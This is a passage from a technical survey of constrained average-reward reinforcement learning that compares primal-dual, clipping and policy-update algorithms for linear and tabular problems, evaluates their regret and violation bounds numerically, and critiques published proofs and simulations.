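Wei and colleagues had already used this reduction for linear problems without constraints when Chen and colleagues applied it to weakly communicating problems with constraints in 2022. For tabular problems, Chen and colleagues use an efficient method based on linear programming that achieves $T^{2/3}$ regret and violation.

Their inefficient $\sqrt T$ algorithm adds constraints to the linear program that limit the span of a bias function. This limit matters because the blocks must be long. The block boundaries cause a total loss of order $T/H$, which is at most $\sqrt T$ only if each block has at least $\sqrt T$ steps. Unless something limits their range, values within such long blocks can become very large, and so can the errors in estimating them.

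Chen and colleagues also report that two earlier papers by Agarwal and colleagues, which claimed results for the same class of problems, appear to be wrong. Chen and colleagues say these papers avoid the problem of controlling the span through a technical mistake.

### Least squares with a relaxed constraint

With few states, an agent can estimate a single table of transition probabilities and use it at every step of a block. This is impractical in large linear problems, so the agent estimates the values $V_{r,h}$ and $V_{g,h}$ directly. The second algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues does this by regression, working backward from $V_{f,H+1}=0$ for $f=r,g$. At step $h$ of block $k$, it computes

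$$\begin{aligned}w_{f,h}&=\Lambda_k^{-1}\sum_{\tau}\phi_\tau\big(f_\tau+V_{f,h+1}(s_{\tau+1})\big),\\ Q_{f,h}(s,a)&=\min\big\{\phi(s,a)^\top w_{f,h}+\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}},\;H\big\},\\ \pi_h(a\mid s)&\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,[\,Q_{r,h}(s,a)+\lambda_kQ_{g,h}(s,a)\,]\big),\\ V_{f,h}(s)&=\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_{f,h}(s,a).\end{aligned}$$

The sum runs over all steps in earlier blocks, and $\Lambda_k$ has the same form as in the optimistic program. The $\beta$ term is an optimism bonus that is large for unfamiliar features. Unlike the fixed-point program, this regression never has the same unknown on both sides, because the agent has already computed $V_{f,h+1}$ by the time it reaches step $h$.

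As in the optimistic program, the policy is softmax instead of greedy because the algorithm estimates reward and utility separately. Smoothing lowers the combined value by at most $\log|A|/\alpha$ per step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The optimal policy does not have to be softmax, because the algorithm constructs its own softmax policies.

The obvious constraint for a block would be $V_{g,1}^\pi(s)\ge Hb$, but even the optimal stationary policy can violate it. For the machine that must be cool 70 percent of the time, the optimal policy's utility bias has a span of 1.75. From a hot start, its expected utility over ten steps is about 5.8 instead of the required 7. Ghosh and colleagues therefore relax the constraint to

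$$V_{g,1}^\pi(s)\ge Hb-\kappa,\qquad\kappa=\max\big\{\mathrm{sp}(v_g^*),\;\mathrm{sp}(v_g^{\bar\pi})-\delta\big\}.$$

Because $\kappa$ is at least $\mathrm{sp}(v_g^*)$, the optimal policy satisfies the relaxed constraint from every starting state. The Slater policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies it with slack of at least $(H-1)\delta$ per block, so the optimal dual variable of the block problem is at most $H/((H-1)\delta)$, or about $1/\delta$.

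After planning, the algorithm updates the dual variable to

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\Big[\lambda_k+\eta\big(Hb-\kappa-V_{g,1}(s_1^k)\big)\Big]_{[0,\,2/\delta]},$$

where $s_1^k$ is the first state of block $k$ and the brackets denote projection onto the interval. (The published pseudocode has $b$ in place of $Hb-\kappa$, but the analysis uses the form above.) The price thus rises when the estimated utility of the new plan is too low. Since the update contains $\kappa$, the learner also needs bounds on the two utility spans.

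The regret has three parts:

- The difference between $HJ_r^*$ and the optimal policy's block value adds up to at most $(T/H)\,\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)$.
- The difference between the optimal policy's block value and that of the agent's policy is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^2T}$.
- The difference between the expected and the collected reward is random noise of order $\sqrt{TH}$.

The learning error contains a factor $H$ because block values can be as large as $H$, and the bonus must be of order $dH$ to cover the errors in estimating them. The factor would be $H^{3/2}$ if the algorithm kept separate data for each position in the block, as an earlier episodic algorithm by the same authors did. The algorithm can pool data across positions because the transition rule is the same at every step.

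Short blocks make the boundaries expensive, and long blocks make learning expensive. Setting the two costs equal, without the span, gives

$$\frac TH=H\sqrt{d^3T}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad H=\frac{T^{1/4}}{d^{3/4}},$$

and both costs are then $(dT)^{3/4}$. With probability at least $1-5p$, the regret is of order $(1+\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*))(dT)^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. The violation has the same rate, with $\kappa$ in place of the reward span, because the relaxation permits an additional shortfall of $\kappa$ in each block. Without pooled data, the same balance would give only $T^{4/5}$.

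The prescribed blocks are short. With ten features, $H$ is between 5 and 6 for a million steps and about 32 for a billion. With 100 features and a million steps, $H$ is 1, so the agent would not plan ahead at all. The bound also equals the trivial value $T$ in this case.

The rate still matched the one Wei and colleagues had proved for efficient learning in linear problems without constraints. It also improved on the $T^{5/6}$ regret of a model-free tabular algorithm by Honghao Wei, Xin Liu and Lei Ying, who assume that every stationary policy has constant gains.

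### Clipping the values to a known span

The block lemma also implies that the cap of $H$ on the values is far too loose. The optimal policy's block values from any two states are each within one span of the same number, so they differ by at most $2\,\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)$ however long the block is. The factor 2 is necessary. In the cycle that alternates between work and rest, the span is 1/2, but in a block of odd length, starting with work earns 1 more than starting with rest.

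PD-LSCVI-UCB, the algorithm in the duality paper by Yu and colleagues, uses this limit. It maintains a single value function for the combined reward $r+\lambda_kg$. Since $\lambda_k$ is at most $2/\delta$, the optimal policy's combined block values vary by at most $2\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)+\frac2\delta\,\mathrm{sp}(v_g^*).$$

At the start of block $k$, the agent sets $V_{H+1}=0$ and computes for $h=H,\ldots,1$

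$$\begin{aligned}w_{h+1}&=\Lambda_k^{-1}\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{\tau+1})-\min_{s'}V_{h+1}(s')\Big),\\ Q_h(s,a)&=\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\lambda_kg(s,a)+\phi(s,a)^\top w_{h+1}+\min_{s'}V_{h+1}(s')+\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}},\;\big(1+\tfrac2\delta\big)H\Big\},\\ \tilde V_h(s)&=\max_aQ_h(s,a),\\ V_h(s)&=\min\Big\{\tilde V_h(s),\;\min_{s'}\tilde V_h(s')+2\zeta\Big\}.\end{aligned}$$

The first line fits only the amount by which the next state's value exceeds the smallest value. The second line adds back this minimum, plus the immediate combined reward and a bonus for unfamiliar features. For simplicity, Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward and utility functions. The third line takes the maximum over actions, and the fourth clips any value that exceeds the smallest one by more than $2\zeta$.

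The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q_h$ at each of the $H$ steps. At the end of the block, it adds the new features to $\Lambda_k$ and updates the price with the utility it has actually collected:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\Big[\lambda_k+\eta\Big(Hb-\sum_{h=1}^Hg(s_h^k,a_h^k)\Big)\Big]_{[0,\,2/\delta]}.$$

Because of this update, the algorithm does not need a separate utility estimate. A greedy policy is therefore safe, because small changes in the weights only slightly change the maximum of the combined value. The algorithm also does not relax the block constraint.

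Clipping keeps the estimates optimistic. If the unclipped estimate $\tilde V_h$ is at least as high as the optimal policy's combined value in every state, then its minimum is at least as high as the minimum of the optimal policy's values. Those values exceed their minimum by at most $2\zeta$, so the clipping threshold is at least as high as all of them. The proof applies this argument at each step, working backward from the end of the block.

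The regression targets now lie between 0 and $2\zeta$. If both spans are 2 and $\delta=0.1$, then $\zeta=2+20\times2=42$, so the targets lie between 0 and 84. For a million steps, the algorithm uses blocks of 100 steps, and without this bound the combined values over a block could reach 2,100. The bonus factor $\beta$ falls to order $(\zeta+1)d$, and the leading part of the learning error becomes $(\zeta+1)\sqrt{d^3T}$, without the factor $H$.

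### Moving the price in large steps

With the factor $H$ gone from the main learning error, much longer blocks might seem affordable. But the price $\lambda$ changes only once per block, which creates another cost. Write $x_k$ for the utility shortfall in block $k$, which is at most $H$ in size. The analysis regroups the two measures as

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Violation}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(\mathrm{Regret}_k+\lambda_kx_k\big)+\sum_{k=1}^K(\lambda-\lambda_k)\,x_k,$$

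where $\mathrm{Regret}_k$ is the regret within block $k$. The first sum measures how well the agent does at the price it actually uses, so it contains the boundary cost $(T/H)\zeta$, the learning error and noise. The second sum is the cost of having used a price other than $\lambda$.

Projection onto $[0,2/\delta]$ never moves the price away from a value in this interval, so

$$(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda)^2\le(\lambda_k-\lambda)^2+2\eta(\lambda_k-\lambda)x_k+\eta^2x_k^2 .$$

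Adding this over all blocks, with $\lambda_1=0$, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^K(\lambda-\lambda_k)\,x_k\le\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta KH^2}{2}.$$

A small step size $\eta$ makes the price slow to respond, and a large one makes it overshoot. Yu and colleagues choose $\eta=2/(\delta\sqrt{KH^2})$, which limits the total to $(2/\delta)\sqrt{TH}$. Up to constants and logarithms, the complete bound is

$$\frac TH\,\zeta+\frac2\delta\sqrt{TH}+(\zeta+1)\big(\sqrt{d^3T}+d^2H\big).$$

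The term $d^2H$ arises because the agent updates $\Lambda_k$ only between blocks. In a few blocks, on the order of $d\log T$, the agent learns so much that $\Lambda_k$ becomes badly out of date.

The first two terms determine the block length. Ignoring $\zeta$ and $\delta$, they balance when $T/H=\sqrt{TH}$, so $H=T^{1/3}$, and each then grows like $T^{2/3}$. The regret bound follows by setting $\lambda=0$, and strong duality gives the bound on violation. With probability at least $1-3p$,

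$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Regret}(T)&=\tilde O\Big(\big(\zeta+\tfrac2\delta\big)T^{2/3}+(\zeta+1)\big(\sqrt{d^3T}+d^2T^{1/3}\big)\Big),\\ \mathrm{Violation}(T)&=\tilde O\Big((\delta\zeta+2)\,T^{2/3}+\delta(\zeta+1)\big(\sqrt{d^3T}+d^2T^{1/3}\big)+\delta\,\mathrm{sp}(v)\sqrt T\Big),\end{aligned}$$

where $v$ is the bias function of the unconstrained problem with reward $r+\lambda^*(g-b)$. In their dependence on $T$, these rates match the efficient tabular result of Chen and colleagues.

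### How large the bounds are

Take again spans of 2 and $\delta=0.1$, with ten features, and ignore all constants and logarithms. The regret bound is then

$$62\,T^{2/3}+43\big(\sqrt{1000\,T}+100\,T^{1/3}\big).$$

At a million steps the bound is about 2.4 million, more than the largest possible regret. It falls below $T$ only after about 6.4 million steps. At a billion steps it is 109 million, or 11 percent of $T$. The $T^{2/3}$ term becomes the largest part of the bound only after about 110 million steps, so before then the exponent 2/3 is a poor guide to the bound's size.

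The table compares this with the $(dT)^{3/4}$ bounds of Ghosh and colleagues for the same problem, assuming $\kappa=2$. All values are percentages of $T$ and exclude the small last term of the newer violation bound.

| Bound | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion | T = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, $(dT)^{3/4}$ algorithm | 53 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Regret, $T^{2/3}$ algorithm | above 100 | 11 | 0.8 |
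| Violation, $(dT)^{3/4}$ algorithm | above 100 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Violation, $T^{2/3}$ algorithm | 24 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

By this rough count, the newer regret bound becomes smaller only after about 2.5 billion steps, although hidden constants could move this point considerably. The newer violation bound is already much smaller at a million steps.

The regret bound starts high because 40 of the 42 units in $\zeta$ come from the utility span times the largest permitted Lagrange multiplier, $2/\delta=20$. In the machine example with a margin of 0.1, the optimal multiplier was only 1/3. Using 1/3 instead of 20 would reduce $\zeta$ to about 2.7, but the clipping range has to be set without knowing the optimal multiplier.

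### Discounting instead of blocks

Yu and colleagues took the idea of clipping from an algorithm for unconstrained linear problems, which Hong, Chae, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs*. That algorithm achieves $\sqrt T$ regret and has no block boundaries, because it replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one.

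Discounting adds about $T(1-\gamma)$ times the span $\mathrm{sp}(v^*)$ to the regret over the whole run, so $\gamma$ should be very close to 1. Discounted values then become very large, but the optimal ones still have a span of at most $2\,\mathrm{sp}(v^*)$, so the agent can clip its estimates to a range of that width. The learning error then no longer grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent can choose $1-\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt T$. For a million steps and $\mathrm{sp}(v^*)=2$, this means $\gamma=0.999$. Discounted values can reach 1,000, but the clipped estimates differ by at most 4, and discounting adds about 2,000 to the regret.

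Each change of plan can add about one span to the regret, so the algorithm, like the optimistic program, starts a new planning period only when the determinant of the feature matrix has doubled. A period can therefore last on the order of $T$ steps.

Such long periods are unsuitable for a primal-dual method because, if the agent updates the dual variable once per period, a single update can be as large as $\eta$ times the period's length. Yu and colleagues cite this instability as their reason for using short blocks of equal length instead of discounting.

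With $N$ periods of equal length, the second sum in the regrouped expression is of order $(2/\delta)\,T/\sqrt N$. For ten features and a million steps, the doubling rule allows about 200 periods. With $\delta=0.1$, this sum is then roughly 1.4 million, more than the number of steps. Updating the Lagrange multiplier more often reduces the sum, but each update requires a new plan, and the plans together can add $N\zeta$ to the total. The two terms balance when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, which again gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$. This calculation applies to methods that incur a full span for each new multiplier and does not show that every efficient algorithm must be this slow.

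Clipping also makes the algorithm slow. To find $\min_{s'}\tilde V_h(s')$, PD-LSCVI-UCB has to evaluate every state, including those the agent has never visited. Its running time is of order $d^2|S||A|T^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For a problem with 10,000 states, ten actions, ten features and a million steps, this is $10^{19}$ operations. For the scheduler with $10^{20}$ states, it is $10^{35}$. The algorithm is therefore usable only when there are few states, even though its regret bound does not depend on their number.

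For unconstrained problems, Hong and Tewari removed this dependence in 2025 by taking the minimum only over states the agent has visited. This adds an error, which they control by keeping successive value estimates close in every state. A changing Lagrange multiplier makes this difficult. In the example with a million steps and $\delta=0.1$, the multiplier can change by up to 0.2 between blocks. A block can contain up to 100 units of utility, so this change alone can shift the block's value by 20. Yu and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm for constrained linear problems can achieve the optimal rate with a running time that does not depend on the number of states. The state-augmentation method of September 2026 does not settle this, because it covers only tabular problems.

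## Updating policies directly when every policy mixes fast

In a block-based algorithm, a new policy can differ completely from the previous one, so every change of the multiplier $\lambda$ can cause a loss of up to a full span. The third algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues avoids this loss by changing its policy only slightly at each update. It is efficient and reaches the $\sqrt T$ rate, but only if every policy mixes fast and explores all the features. It extends MDP-EXP2, an algorithm by Wei and colleagues for unconstrained problems.

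### One epoch of the algorithm

The agent divides the run into epochs of $B$ steps and follows one policy $\pi_k$ throughout epoch $k$. Within each epoch, it repeatedly lets $N=8\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}\log T$ steps pass, then records its total reward $R_m$ and total utility $G_m$ over the next $N$ steps. The chain mixes during each gap, so the recorded trajectories are nearly independent.

The total over a trajectory contains information about its first action. If the trajectory starts in state $s$ with action $a$, then

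$$\mathbb E[R_m]\approx N J_r^{\pi_k}+q_r^{\pi_k}(s,a),$$

because the effect of the start fades within $N$ steps.

The algorithm assumes that $q_r^\pi$ and $q_g^\pi$ are linear in the features for every policy. Given fast mixing, this is weaker than assuming a linear CMDP, and Wei and colleagues point to a queueing network where only the weaker assumption holds. Let $(s_m,a_m)$ be the first state and action of trajectory $m$. At the end of the epoch, the agent computes

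$$\begin{aligned}M_k&=\sum_m\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s_m)\,\phi(s_m,a)\phi(s_m,a)^\top,\\ w_{r,k}&=M_k^{-1}\sum_m\phi(s_m,a_m)R_m,\qquad w_{g,k}=M_k^{-1}\sum_m\phi(s_m,a_m)G_m,\\ \pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)&\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,\phi(s,a)^\top(w_{r,k}+\lambda_kw_{g,k})\big),\\ \lambda_{k+1}&=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(b-\hat J_k)\big]_{[0,\,2/\delta]}.\end{aligned}$$

The second line estimates the action values by regression. If the smallest eigenvalue of $M_k$ is too low for a reliable estimate, the agent sets both weight vectors to zero, which leaves the policy unchanged. The third line shifts probability toward actions with a high combined value. The term $NJ$ is the same for all actions, so it does not affect the new policy.

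The dual variable update uses the utility gain alone, but the regression estimates only the sum of this gain and the action values. The agent therefore estimates the gain separately as $\hat J_k$, the average utility over the epoch excluding its first $N$ steps.

In the earlier machine example, the operator can run the machine fast or gently while it is cool, and it has to be cool 70 percent of the time. The first policy chooses between the two settings with equal probability and keeps the machine cool only 61.5 percent of the time. Under this policy, running fast has an action value 0.154 higher than running gently for reward and 0.462 lower for utility. At $\lambda=0$ and with $\alpha=1$, the update multiplies the odds of running fast by $e^{0.154}\approx1.17$. Since utility is too low, $\lambda$ rises, and once it exceeds 1/3, running gently has the higher combined value. At $\lambda=1$,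 the same action values would multiply the odds of running fast by 0.74.

The policy depends on the past only through the sum of all weight vectors $w_{r,j}+\lambda_jw_{g,j}$. The agent can therefore store this sum as $d$ numbers and compute action probabilities only in the states it visits. This would be feasible even with the scheduler's $10^{20}$ states.

### Why frequent updates are affordable

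For the combined reward $r+\lambda_kg$, the difference in gain between the optimal feasible policy $\pi^*$ and the current one is

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_k}=\sum_s\mu_{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_k(a\mid s)\big)\,q^{\pi_k}(s,a).$$

For each state, the inner sum is the loss in a separate online learning problem, where the actions' payoffs may change between epochs. The guarantee for exponential reweighting holds for any sequence of payoffs, so the proof can let them change with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier.

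Each update changes the bias function by at most order $\alpha N^3/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how well every policy explores the features. Since $\alpha$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, these changes add up to order $\sqrt T$ over the run. Changes in the dual variable add about $(2/\delta)\sqrt{TB}$ to the bound, the same term as for the block algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, but with the epoch length $B$ in place of the block length $H$. $B$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, whereas $H$ grows like $T^{1/4}$.

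Short epochs give noisy value estimates. Two earlier algorithms for unconstrained problems, POLITEX and AAPI, use long epochs to estimate values accurately and obtain regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and $T^{2/3}$ under the same assumptions. Wei and colleagues reduce the regret to order $\sqrt T$ because their estimates are nearly unbiased, so the noise largely averages out over many epochs.

They also show that the exponential update is a form of natural policy gradient, a method that Kakade introduced in 2002. Natural policy gradient adjusts a policy's parameters, accounting for how strongly each one affects the action probabilities. Methods for neural network policies use the same idea.

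### What the exploration condition rules out

Besides the uniform mixing condition described earlier, the analysis requires a constant $\sigma>0$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\Big)\ge\sigma,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In other words, the data from any policy must vary enough in every direction of the feature space to estimate all $d$ weights. The algorithm needs this because it has no optimism bonus that would lead it to try unfamiliar actions.

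The condition fails for every tabular problem in which some state offers a choice of actions. Each state-action pair has its own feature, so the matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the long-run frequencies of the pairs. If the operator always runs the machine gently, the entry for running fast is zero. The scheduler has the same problem if a feature measures the queue at machine 7, because that feature stays at zero in the long run when all jobs go to machine 1.

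The condition can hold only if every policy, on its own, visits state-action pairs whose features span the whole feature space. Even an agent that always runs the machine gently would then collect enough data to work out the value of running it fast. This is a strong requirement, and it becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows.

The eigenvalues of the matrix sum to its trace, which is the average of $\|\phi(s,a)\|^2$. The papers scale the features so that this average is at most 2. The smallest of the $d$ eigenvalues is therefore at most $2/d$, which gives

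$$\frac1\sigma\ge\frac d2 .$$

With 100 features, $\sigma$ is at most 0.02. A bound that contains $1/\sigma$ grows at least linearly with the number of features $d$, even if $d$ does not appear in it.

Ghosh and colleagues write that the condition could instead hold for only one known policy, citing Wei and colleagues. But Wei and colleagues say only that the assumption can potentially be weakened. They omit the details and leave weakening it with a similar regret bound as an open question. One difficulty is that the agent must sometimes follow the exploratory policy, which may earn little reward. Following it for 1 percent of a million steps can increase the regret by as much as 10,000.

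### How long the run has to be

With probability at least $1-4p$, the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Regret}(T)&=\tilde O\Big(\big(1+\tfrac2\delta\big)\frac{\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3T}}{\sigma}\Big),\\ \mathrm{Violation}(T)&=\tilde O\Big((2+\delta)\frac{\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3T}}{\sigma}\Big),\end{aligned}$$

where the logarithmic factors depend on $p$. The original MDP-EXP2 bound has the same dependence on $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, $\sigma$ and $T$ but holds only in expectation.

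For $t_{\mathrm{mix}}=10$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the common factor is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1000\,T}}{0.01}\approx3162\sqrt T,$$

which is smaller than $T$ only after 10 million steps. With a Slater margin of $\delta=0.1$, the factors in front raise this threshold to about 44 million steps for the violation and 4.4 billion for the regret.

These figures omit constants and logarithms, which also appear in the prescribed epoch length, $B=32N\log(dT)/\sigma$. With 100 features, a single epoch takes about 110 million steps, so an agent with a shorter run would never update its initial uniform policy.

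The published proof supports only a bound that is larger than the theorem states and grows faster as $\sigma$ shrinks. Ghosh and colleagues bound the value estimates by their largest possible size, of order $N/\sigma$, whereas Wei and colleagues use the average of the squared estimates, which is smaller. Even with the best choice of $\alpha$, the terms in the proof for the constrained problem add up to order $\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3T}/\sigma^{3/2}$. This has the same rate in $T$ as the stated bound, but in this example it is ten times as large and exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about a billion steps.

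### The tabular ergodic algorithm

For ergodic problems with few states, Chen and colleagues had already obtained $\sqrt T$ regret by updating policies directly. Their algorithm does not require every policy to try every action. It builds on MDP-OOMD, a tabular algorithm from Wei and colleagues' paper on model-free learning. MDP-OOMD divides each observed total by the probability of the action taken. If that probability is 0.001, a single total is multiplied by 1,000, which can change the policy abruptly.

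Chen and colleagues first estimate the value of each state. They average the combined reward and utility over separate trajectories of length $N=\tilde O(t_{\mathrm{mix}})$ that start there. With $\hat V_k(s)$ for this average and $\hat P_k$ for the observed transition frequencies, they then compute

$$\hat q_k(s,a)=r(s,a)+\lambda_kg(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_k(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_k(s').$$

(The original constraint is an upper limit on a cost, which this formula translates into a utility.) For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the estimate is at most of order $N$, however rarely the policy takes an action. This controls the span of the estimates without planning in the estimated model, which may not be ergodic. A bonus for rarely tried state-action pairs compensates for errors in $\hat P_k$.

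With high probability, the algorithm achieves

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Regret}(T)&=\tilde O\Big(\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^2t_{\mathrm{hit}}}{\delta}\big(\sqrt{S^3AT}+\sqrt{S\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}t_{\mathrm{hit}}T}+S^2A\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}t_{\mathrm{hit}}\big)+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}t_{\mathrm{hit}}}{\delta^2}\Big),\\ \mathrm{Violation}(T)&=\tilde O\Big(\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^4t_{\mathrm{hit}}^2S^3A+t_{\mathrm{mix}}^5t_{\mathrm{hit}}^3S}{\delta^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3t_{\mathrm{hit}}^2S^2A}{\delta}\Big).\end{aligned}$$

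An earlier algorithm by Singh and colleagues had regret and constraint violation of order $T^{2/3}$. Here the violation does not grow with $T$, apart from logarithms, because the algorithm uses a slightly stricter threshold than $b$. Ghosh and colleagues use the same technique to reach zero violation in sufficiently long runs.

But the constant is very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, $t_{\mathrm{mix}}=10$, $\delta=0.1$ and the smallest possible $t_{\mathrm{hit}}$ of 10, the violation bound is about 300 billion, and the regret bound falls below $T$ only after about 580 billion steps. Both figures ignore constant factors and logarithms.

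### A simulation with a ten-state queue

Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated wireless node with a queue of at most nine packets. At each step, zero to three packets arrive, 0.55 on average. The node transmits at power 0.1, which sends a packet with probability 0.09, or at power 0.9, which sends one with probability 0.81. The reward is 1 minus the power, and the utility is 1 minus a tenth of the queue length. Utility has to average at least 0.7, so the average queue may not exceed three packets.

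The experiment averaged five trials of 500,000 steps each. The plots show regret per step, violation per step and total violation for two versions of the algorithm, which tighten the threshold by 0.01 and 0.1. In both versions, the agent began with an infeasible policy that had low regret. Regret per step then rose as the dual variable increased and the agent corrected the violation. It fell again after about 100,000 steps with the smaller tightening and 50,000 with the larger one. Violation per step approached zero in both cases, and total violation also returned to zero with the larger tightening.

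The simulation thus shows the dual variable correcting an initially infeasible policy, but it does not test the theorem, because the environment violates both extra assumptions. The uniform mixing condition fails because, as with the job scheduler, an empty queue and a full one cannot reach the same length in one step. The value of $\sigma$ is zero because the 20 features correspond one to one to the 20 state-action pairs, which also means the test involves no generalization across states.

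The experiments also used much shorter epochs than the theory prescribes, with $B=200$ and $N=10$, and an eigenvalue threshold tuned to 0.05. Even with $t_{\mathrm{mix}}=1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the largest $\sigma$ that 20 such features could allow, the formula for $B$ gives more than a million steps, twice the length of the run.

These settings are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm as described. An epoch of 200 steps contains ten trajectories, and $M_k$ has a positive smallest eigenvalue only if all ten trajectories start in different states. If the starting states were independent, this would happen in fewer than one in 2,700 epochs, and the run has only 2,500 epochs. An agent that followed the description exactly would hardly ever update its policy, so the simulation code presumably differed from the description.

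The plots include no other algorithm. Ghosh and colleagues report that violation kept oscillating in a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, and attribute this to a dual step size of 1. But Chen and colleagues' published algorithm divides the dual variable by a factor of order $\sqrt T$ before using it to weight the constraint, so the weight also changes in small steps. The two experiments also used different utility functions, so they can't be used to judge which algorithm controls violation better.

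## Transient states, neural critics and uncertain dynamics

The primal-dual method in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* reaches an average error of order $1/\sqrt T$ for general parameterized policies, but it requires an ergodic process and a linear critic. The critic estimates the current policy's value function, and the actor uses these estimates to improve the policy. Later work allows transient states, neural critics, or transition probabilities that differ from those in training.

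### Why transient states disturb the critic

A linear critic approximates the bias $v(s)$ by $\phi(s)^\top w$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it changes $w$ by a small multiple of

$$\phi(s)\big[r-\hat J+\phi(s')^\top w-\phi(s)^\top w\big],$$

where $\hat J$ is the estimated gain and the bracket is the error in the Bellman equation for this step. On average over the long-run distribution, the part that depends on $w$ is $-Mw$, with $M=\mathbb E[\phi(s)(\phi(s)-\phi(s'))^\top]$. If $Mx=0$ for some direction $x$, the average update does not correct errors in that direction. In an ergodic process with one feature per state, the only such direction raises all values by the same constant, which is harmless.

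The machine with a break-in state has a second such direction. The break-in state is transient, so the long-run distribution gives it no weight, and $M$ contains no information about its value. But a single transition out of the break-in state still changes the estimate of that value. The convergence proof does not cover this case, because it requires that individual updates never change a direction that the average update does not change.

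Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) identified this problem in the unconstrained case in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*. They note that careful feature selection can't generally prevent it, because the uncorrected directions depend on which states are transient. The requirement does hold if all samples come from the recurrent class.

### Burn-in

Satheesh and Aggarwal therefore start every epoch with a burn-in: the agent follows the new policy for $B$ steps and discards the data. The hitting time $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$ bounds the expected time to reach the recurrent class, so the chance of not reaching it within $2C_{\mathrm{hit}}$ steps is at most 1/2 from any starting state. The chance of failure after $B$ steps is then about $2^{-B/(2C_{\mathrm{hit}})}$ at most. There are about $T/\log T$ epochs, and a failure in any of them can cost at most $T$, so failures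 add at most

$$\frac{T^2\,2^{-B/(2C_{\mathrm{hit}})}}{\log T}$$

to the expected regret. With $B=c\log_2T$ and $c>4C_{\mathrm{hit}}$, this is negligible.

For the break-in machine, $C_{\mathrm{hit}}=50$, so a run of a million steps needs a burn-in of about 4,000 steps per epoch. With $T/\log_2T\approx50{,}000$ epochs, burn-in would take 200 million steps, 200 times the length of the run. The published regret calculation leaves these steps out.

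The theorem's assumptions suggest a remedy. They require the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to exist and be bounded for every state, action and parameter, which is possible only if every policy takes every action with positive probability. The same transitions are then possible under all policies, so all policies have the same recurrent class, and no action leads out of it. One burn-in at the start of the run is therefore enough, and for the break-in machine it would take about 2,000 steps.

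This also limits what the theorem adds to the ergodic results. The theorem covers start-up phases and fixed cycles, but not a scheduler that sends every job to machine 1 and abandons the other queues. It also requires every parameter to affect the agent's choices in recurrent states, so the policy cannot have separate parameters for the start-up phase.

The breakable machine from the discussion of multichain processes shows how weak the benchmark can be in this setting. Suppose one parameter sets the probability of choosing the fast setting, whether or not the machine is broken, and every policy in the class sometimes runs the machine fast and eventually breaks it. Within this class the process is unichain, the broken state is the only recurrent state, and every policy has a gain of 0. Ganesh and Aggarwal compare the agent only with the best policy in this class, not with the best stationary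 policy overall. A long enough burn-in will break the machine, but the agent has no regret by this standard.

### Why the unconstrained method does not carry over

Ganesh and Aggarwal (NeurIPS 2025) deal with transient states and cycles by averaging over batches of about $\sqrt T$ steps, with about $2\log T$ batches per epoch. In a run of a million steps, an epoch takes about 28,000 steps, so the policy changes only about 36 times.

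A constrained agent also has to adjust the dual variable $\lambda$. By the earlier estimate for $N$ equal periods, the loss from delayed adjustments is about $(2/\delta)T/\sqrt N$. With $N$ of order $\sqrt T$, this loss grows like $T^{3/4}$. With $\delta=0.1$ and 36 updates, it is about 3.3 million, which exceeds the length of the run. In a preprint, Satheesh and Aggarwal therefore use short epochs and the multi-level Monte Carlo (MLMC) estimator, which averages over a random number of steps and has the bias of a much longer average. With a maximum length of about a million steps, the estimator needs only 20 steps on average.

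### The Poisson equation in place of mixing

Earlier analyses of this estimator relied on exponential mixing, which a periodic chain lacks. Satheesh and Aggarwal use the Poisson equation instead. For a quantity $f(s)$ whose long-run average is zero, it reads

$$h(s)=f(s)+\mathbb E\big[h(s')\mid s\big].$$

This is the average-reward Bellman equation with $f=r-J$ and $h=v$. Solving for $f$ and adding over $N$ steps gives

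$$\sum_{t=1}^Nf(s_t)=h(s_1)-h(s_{N+1})+\sum_{t=1}^N\Big(h(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[h(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\big]\Big).$$

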